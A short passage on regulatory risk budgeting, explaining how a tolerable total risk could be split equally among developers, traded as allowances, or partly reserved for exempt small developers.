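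Dividing the tolerable total equally among developers would keep their combined risk within it. If the total were 100 in a million, ten developers could each have a limit of 10 in a million. If an eleventh arrived, either everyone's limit would fall to about 9 in a million or the newcomer would have to buy an allowance from another developer. This arrangement would be fair to the public but awkward for a company that had planned its safety work around the old limit.

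An exemption for small developers could still save a regulator from spending more on inspections than they are worth, but the regulator would have to set aside part of the total for it. If it reserved 10 of the 100 points for small developers and exempted those with a risk below 1 in a million, it could admit ten of them without examining each one's reasons. The eleventh would need a justification, even if its risk were no greater than the others'.
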